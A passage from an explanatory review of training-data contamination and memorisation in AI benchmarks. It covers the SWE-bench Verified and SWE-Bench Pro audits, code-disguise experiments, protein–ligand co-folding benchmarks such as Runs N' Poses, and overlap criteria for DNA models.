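This procedure gave one apparently significant result, with p = 0.0075. However, the correction for style depends on how the reference items are split. Across repeated random splits, the correction varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the chance results in the last step. Including that uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745, so the paper gives no verdict.

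The method also failed to detect contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, at both levels tested. There is currently no good reason to rely on it, although models trained on the items more often might show a stronger signal.

### Models that knew the answers to SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create, was still worth reporting. The benchmark consists of 500 tasks from open-source software projects. In each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then changes the code to fix it. A program checks the result with tests that the model cannot see. The original developers' solutions are public, so they can end up in training data.

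OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an automated form of completion test. GPT-5 received a task, its solution and its tests, then had 15 turns to get a target model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash) to reveal details that the target had not been given. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases. All three targets reproduced the original solution, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks.

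The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest memorisation. GPT-5.2 learned that some login code should not query the database when the username is missing, and it wrote the exact line that the developers had added, but a good programmer might have written something very similar. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, which is much harder to guess. But that comment was in the project's code before the fix, so the quotation is better evidence that the model had memorised the project than that it had memorised the solution. Gemini 3 Flash described a task's problem and solution when given only the task's ID, from which it could not have guessed them.

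OpenAI did not run the test on matched tasks known to be absent from the training data. The closest control was SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, where OpenAI found far fewer and milder cases and no complete solution. This suggests that the procedure does not produce apparent memorisation on every task, but Pro's tasks are also longer, which would make their solutions harder to reproduce from memory.

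### Faulty tests that reward memory

The other problem was the grading. OpenAI had software engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One task was to make a program use Python's type hints when drawing diagrams, but its tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

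These tasks were unusually hard, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI about its own runs of the test, had estimated an error rate of 5–10%. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

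Such faults make memorisation more useful, because a model that has memorised the original solution can also supply the required name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software introduced an option called "edit_only", which the hidden tests required. The model could have learned this from the project's release notes without having seen the benchmark.

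Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of unstated names in another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Parts of the work that depended on such a name failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts that did not depend on one. Removing the affected tests shifted the models' scores on individual projects but left their ranking largely unchanged.

Other faults raise scores without memorisation. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 solutions to tasks from the original SWE-bench, in which about a third of the problem descriptions contained the complete solution. It also cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, which found that 7.8% of the accepted solutions were wrong. A model may also be able to look up the answer during the test, because a project's stored history can include the later fix. Epoch AI deletes that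 part of the history before running the test.

### Disguising the code

OpenAI showed that models had memorised some solutions, but not how much this raised their scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They first revealed each task's description to a model piece by piece, without the code, and had experts judge whether the model supplied details it had not been given. Each model did so for more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the solution or tests for more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where the model named the right file, which someone who knows the project well might also be able to do.

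They then disguised the projects without changing how the programs worked. They reworded the descriptions, reordered and rewrote parts of the code, and replaced the names, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite".

| Model and tasks | Solved, original code | Solved, disguised code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
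| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The last row checks whether the disguise makes tasks harder in general. Chen and colleagues conclude that it does not, but the evidence is weak because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 newer tasks. Losing about a quarter of its successes, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks, a drop that chance could hide.

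New names block memorised solutions, but they can also make familiar software harder to work with. A programmer who knows a project well would work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it, and that knowledge is useful for new tasks too. In the three models for which the researchers tested renaming separately, it accounted for most of the drop, while rewording the descriptions made little or no difference. The 6–14 points that the models lost on SWE-bench Verified therefore probably include some loss of ordinary familiarity with the software, so they don't measure only how much memorised solutions had inflated the scores.

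### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check put the share at 27.4%, and experienced engineers put it at 34.1%.

Some of these tasks, only 4.1% of the benchmark by the first count and 9.4% by the second, have tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass. In the rest, which make up 23–25% of the benchmark, a correct solution can fail because the tests are too strict or the description is poor. The best model passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so it must have passed some of these. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or remembered them, and we cannot tell which from the audit.

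In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that developers continued to advertise these scores while acknowledging the problem in notes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it mentioned evidence of memorisation in a note to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic said in its notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some of the problems in both benchmarks. OpenAI did not publish which Pro tasks it had found to be broken, so other developers cannot exclude them and recalculate their scores. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with the results of such audits and leak checks, and with a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

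## Overlap as a matter of degree in models of proteins and DNA

Models that predict the shapes of proteins learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that gives the release date of every structure. Researchers can search it for overlap without the indirect tests that closed language models require. Deciding what counts as a match is difficult, because most new structures resemble older ones to some degree.

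### What a co-folding model generates

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs are small molecules that work by binding in a pocket of a protein. A molecule that does this is called a ligand, and the way it sits in the pocket is called its pose. A co-folding model receives the protein's amino-acid sequence and a description of the ligand's atoms and bonds, then generates the three-dimensional positions of the atoms in both. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, is the best-known example. Like many image generators, it is a diffusion model, but researchers can check its output against the correct structure, measured by X-ray crystallography.

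Proteins that evolved from a common ancestor often have similar binding pockets, and chemists often test many variants of one molecule on the same protein. A new structure may therefore combine a familiar protein with a new ligand, a familiar ligand with a new protein, or slight variants of both.

### Runs N' Poses

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a benchmark that measures this resemblance. Their 2025 preprint had a question as its title, *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* The benchmark, Runs N' Poses, has 2,600 structures released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models they compared (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1). They searched the older structures for the closest match to each test structure, using this measure:

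> similarity = overlap of the two ligand poses × share of the test pocket that aligns with the older pocket

The overlap accounts for both the ligands' volume and the placement of their chemical features. If 60% of the pocket aligns and the poses overlap by 80%, the similarity is 48 on a scale from 0 to 100.

A prediction counted as successful if the ligand's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms of their measured positions and the distances between ligand and protein were accurate. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long. For all four models, the success rate rose with similarity to the training data. AlphaFold 3 had a slightly higher success rate than the others.

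*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) gives figures for AlphaFold 3 and three other models on the 90 ligands in the least similar group.

| Model | Correct poses among the 90 least similar ligands |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 3 | 26 (29%) |
| ESMFold2 | 25 (28%) |
| Protenix-v1 | 19 (21%) |
| OpenDDE | 14 (16%) |

For comparison, *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) reports a 74.4% success rate for AlphaFold 3 on Runs N' Poses structures released after June 2023, across all similarity levels. That figure uses a different definition of success and counts the best of five attempts, so only part of the difference comes from similarity.

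The models usually predicted the protein correctly. AlphaFold 3 modelled the pocket well for 92% of the ligands. Even in the group with similarities of 30–40, the test proteins shared on average more than 60% of their sequence with the closest training match. Most failures therefore seem to involve an unfamiliar ligand pose in a fairly familiar pocket.

The models did somewhat better on molecules that occur in many different proteins, such as the cofactors that help enzymes work. These molecules account for most of the successes in the least similar groups. Training on a molecule in many pockets apparently helps a model place it in a new one, which is a form of generalisation. Most drug-like molecules appear in too few structures to provide this benefit.

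### Why a date cutoff leaves overlap

All the test structures in Runs N' Poses are newer than the four models' training data, yet 75% of the ligands have a similarity to that data above 50. In PoseBusters, an older benchmark that developers often use, the share is 87%. A cutoff date keeps the test structures themselves out of the training data but not other structures that closely resemble them, and researchers keep publishing new structures of proteins that already interest them.

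The mixture of test cases can therefore change a score even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of cases with a similarity above 50 and on 30% of the rest. It would score 75% on a benchmark with the first mixture and 82% on one with the second.

Stricter filters also miss closely related structures. For validation, AlphaFold 3's developers used thresholds of 40% shared protein sequence and 85% similarity between ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues found pairs of structures below one of these thresholds whose ligands had nearly the same pose in nearly the same pocket.

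Even the date can be ambiguous, because researchers often deposit a structure months before the archive releases it. In *BioEmu2*, Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) made their own version of the Runs N' Poses benchmark by removing 584 structures that were deposited by the cutoff but released after it. PoseBusters also contains some structures from before AlphaFold 3's cutoff. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), which compares AlphaFold 3's output on different types of computer chip, notes that 21 of the 60 PoseBusters structures it uses may have been in the training data. This overlap does not matter for comparing chips, but it can raise the success rate.

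A later cutoff makes a good test harder to build because, as the archive grows, fewer of the later structures lack a close relative in it. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a version of the benchmark without the most common ligands, has 477 structures with a similarity of 80–100 and only 76 below 20.

### Memory, difficulty and missing information

Success might also fall as similarity falls because unfamiliar structures are harder to predict. Škrinjar and colleagues checked this with Glide, a conventional docking program that searches for a good fit between a ligand and a given protein shape. Given the measured protein shape and the pocket's location, Glide did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the unfamiliar cases are no harder once the shape of the pocket is known. A co-folding model has to predict that shape too, and docking into AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins worked less well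 on the unfamiliar cases. Small errors in the predicted pocket may therefore explain part of the decline.

Another comparison used a method that mostly copies. It placed the new ligand where the old one had been in the most similar training structure, then made small adjustments to avoid collisions. On familiar cases it came close to AlphaFold 3 when only the ligand's position was scored. The method had an unfair advantage, because choosing the most similar structure required knowing the right answer. The result still shows that a high score on familiar cases requires little understanding of how molecules bind.

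Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise poses. To establish this by the counterfactual definition, someone would have to retrain a model without the relatives of a test structure. Comparing Boltz-1 with Boltz-2 is a rough substitute, since Boltz-2's training data run to June 2023 and include over 25,000 more archive entries. With the additional data, more test structures had a close relative in the training set, but accuracy at a given level of similarity did not noticeably improve. This is only suggestive, because the two models also differ in other ways.

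In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) sorted proteins by the number of known structures in their family. They tested several methods on 50 proteins that were the only ones in their family with a known structure and on 50 from well-studied families.

| Method | Only known structure in its family | Well-studied family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| smina (conventional docking) | 62% | 86% |
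| SigmaDock (learned docking) | 52% | 80% |
| DiffDock-L (learned docking) | 18% | 54% |
| Boltz-2, protein sequence only | 2% | 66% |
| Boltz-2, with related sequences | 46% | 66% |

Unlike in the Glide experiment, the conventional program, smina, also did worse on the unfamiliar proteins. With 50 proteins in each group, its gap of 24 points is unlikely to be due to chance, so the proteins from rare families were probably harder. SigmaDock's gap was only slightly larger.

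The two Boltz-2 rows differ only in the input. Co-folding models normally also receive an alignment, a list of related sequences from other organisms. Amino acids that change together across the list are often close to each other in the folded protein, which helps the model predict the shape. Adding the alignment raised Boltz-2's success on the rare families from 2% to 46% and made no difference on the well-studied ones. Much of the original gap therefore came from the missing alignment. A missing alignment cannot explain the decline in Runs N' Poses, where all four models received alignments.

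Boltz-2 had probably trained on all the test structures in this experiment, including the rare ones, because they date from 2019 or earlier. The experiment therefore resembles a comparison between texts that appear once in a corpus and texts with hundreds of near-duplicates.

### Newer models on unfamiliar structures

Dobles and colleagues, at the company Genesis Molecular AI, trained their model, Pearl, partly on a large set of synthetic structures, which they made by fitting virtual ligands into known proteins with physics-based methods. Pearl succeeded on 85.2% of the Runs N' Poses structures they used and generally outperformed the other models in the groups least similar to the training data. In a separate experiment, a smaller version improved as the share of synthetic data grew. Dobles and colleagues nevertheless write that signs of memorisation persist. Both Pearl and Boltz-2 wrongly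 placed one inhibitor of a coronavirus enzyme in a part of the pocket that other inhibitors occupy in the training data.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that its drug design engine, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the structures with a similarity below 20. If so, the decline on unfamiliar structures is not a fixed limit of such models. But IsoDDE is proprietary, as the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International notes, so outsiders cannot check how much its training data resemble the test data.

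Progress among models that outsiders can run is less clear. None of the three newer models in Jang and colleagues' comparison beat AlphaFold 3 on the least similar ligands. Combining information from all four models raised Protenix-v1 from 19 correct poses to 23 and ESMFold2 from 25 to 26, the same number as AlphaFold 3. With 90 ligands, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### When relying on similar cases is legitimate

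Chemists also reason from similar cases. A team that has studied one protein for years usually wants to know how the next variant of a known molecule will bind, and a model that relies on earlier structures of that protein may predict this well. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, using hundreds of structures they had measured of Mac1, a coronavirus protein, bound to different ligands. They had not published these structures, so none could have been in the training data, although up to 326 others from the same project were public before the models' cutoffs.

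AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each correctly predicted about 70% of the ligand poses in 489 unpublished structures, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a conventional docking program. AlphaFold 3's errors were not meaningfully related to how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data.

This is consistent with Runs N' Poses, because all the ligands bind in the same region of one familiar protein, and most belong to four chemical groups. The similarity measure compared only the ligands' chemical structures, so a ligand could count as dissimilar even if the training data included others that bind in much the same way. The 70% figure is relevant to a team working on Mac1, but a team working on an unstudied protein should expect a much lower one.

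Relying on similar cases can cause errors when a new case differs in an important way. In 20 of the Mac1 structures, a loop of the protein had moved to open the pocket, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these changes. It often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong, which suggests that it had learned typical positions more than the forces that produce them. Škrinjar and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers changed the amino acids in a pocket so that the ligand should no longer bind. The models' predictions did not reflect the changes, much as a language model may give a memorised answer to a mathematics problem after its numbers have been changed.

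Performance also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues also used molecules from three earlier drug searches, whose binding had been tested in the laboratory. AlphaFold 3's confidence score ranked the binder above the non-binder in 56%, 61% and 46% of random pairs, depending on the protein, compared with 50% expected by chance. Docking did so in 71–79% of pairs, but it had an advantage because researchers had used it to choose which molecules to test. Even so, success at placing known ligands in Mac1 clearly did not carry over to finding new ones.

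A model can also score well through familiarity that doesn't help a chemist. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues examined predictions of how strongly ligands bind. Across many proteins, the co-folding models' predictions had a correlation of 0.588 with the measurements, while predicting the average binding strength for each protein's family gave 0.564. That average is the same for every molecule a chemist might try on one protein, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

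### Exact matching in DNA

DNA sequences are written in four letters, and related stretches occur within one genome, between people and between species. The model in *Rethinking Genomic Modeling Through Optical Character Recognition* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reads DNA as images of printed pages and was tested on sequences of up to 450,000 letters. Xiang and colleagues counted a test sequence as overlapping only if all of it appeared in the training data, and found 12 such sequences among 4,297, or 0.3%.

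The argument for such a strict criterion is that short matches mean little in DNA. There are about 1.1 trillion possible runs of 20 letters. Even if DNA were random, a sequence of 450,000 letters would share about 1,300 such runs with a genome of 3.2 billion letters, roughly the size of the human one. Real genomes also contain many repeats, including one of about 300 letters that occurs more than a million times in the human genome. A rule based on short runs would flag every test sequence, including those that share only common repeats with the training data.

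Requiring a complete match goes to the other extreme, because a single changed letter makes a sequence count as new. Two people's DNA differs at roughly one letter in a thousand, so their versions of the same 450,000-letter stretch would differ in about 450 places and would not match. Two sequences from the same genome would also fail to match if one started 100 letters later, although they would share 99.98% of their letters. The criterion also misses related genes and the same stretch read from the opposite strand. The 0.3% figure is therefore a minimum, and it is a poor guide to how closely the other 4,285 sequences resembled the training data.

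Dividing the training data into segments can also hide overlap. *GENEMASK* (Roy, Wallat and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier models, DNABert and LOGO, that were trained on the entire human reference genome in segments of up to 510 letters. Searching those segments for a complete copy of a 450,000-letter test sequence would find nothing, even if together they covered the whole sequence.

Such overlap matters less than overlap that includes the answers. These models first learn from DNA alone, for example by filling in hidden letters. Seeing a test sequence at this stage may make it easier for the model to process, but does not show the model what the test asks for, such as which stretches are where a cell starts to read a gene. Later training teaches the model this task using data that include the answers, so overlap at that stage could raise the score much more.

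A graded measure would be more informative than either extreme. Researchers could exclude common repeats, calculate the share of each test sequence that lies in long stretches nearly matching the training data, and plot accuracy against that share. They would have to do this separately for the two stages of training.
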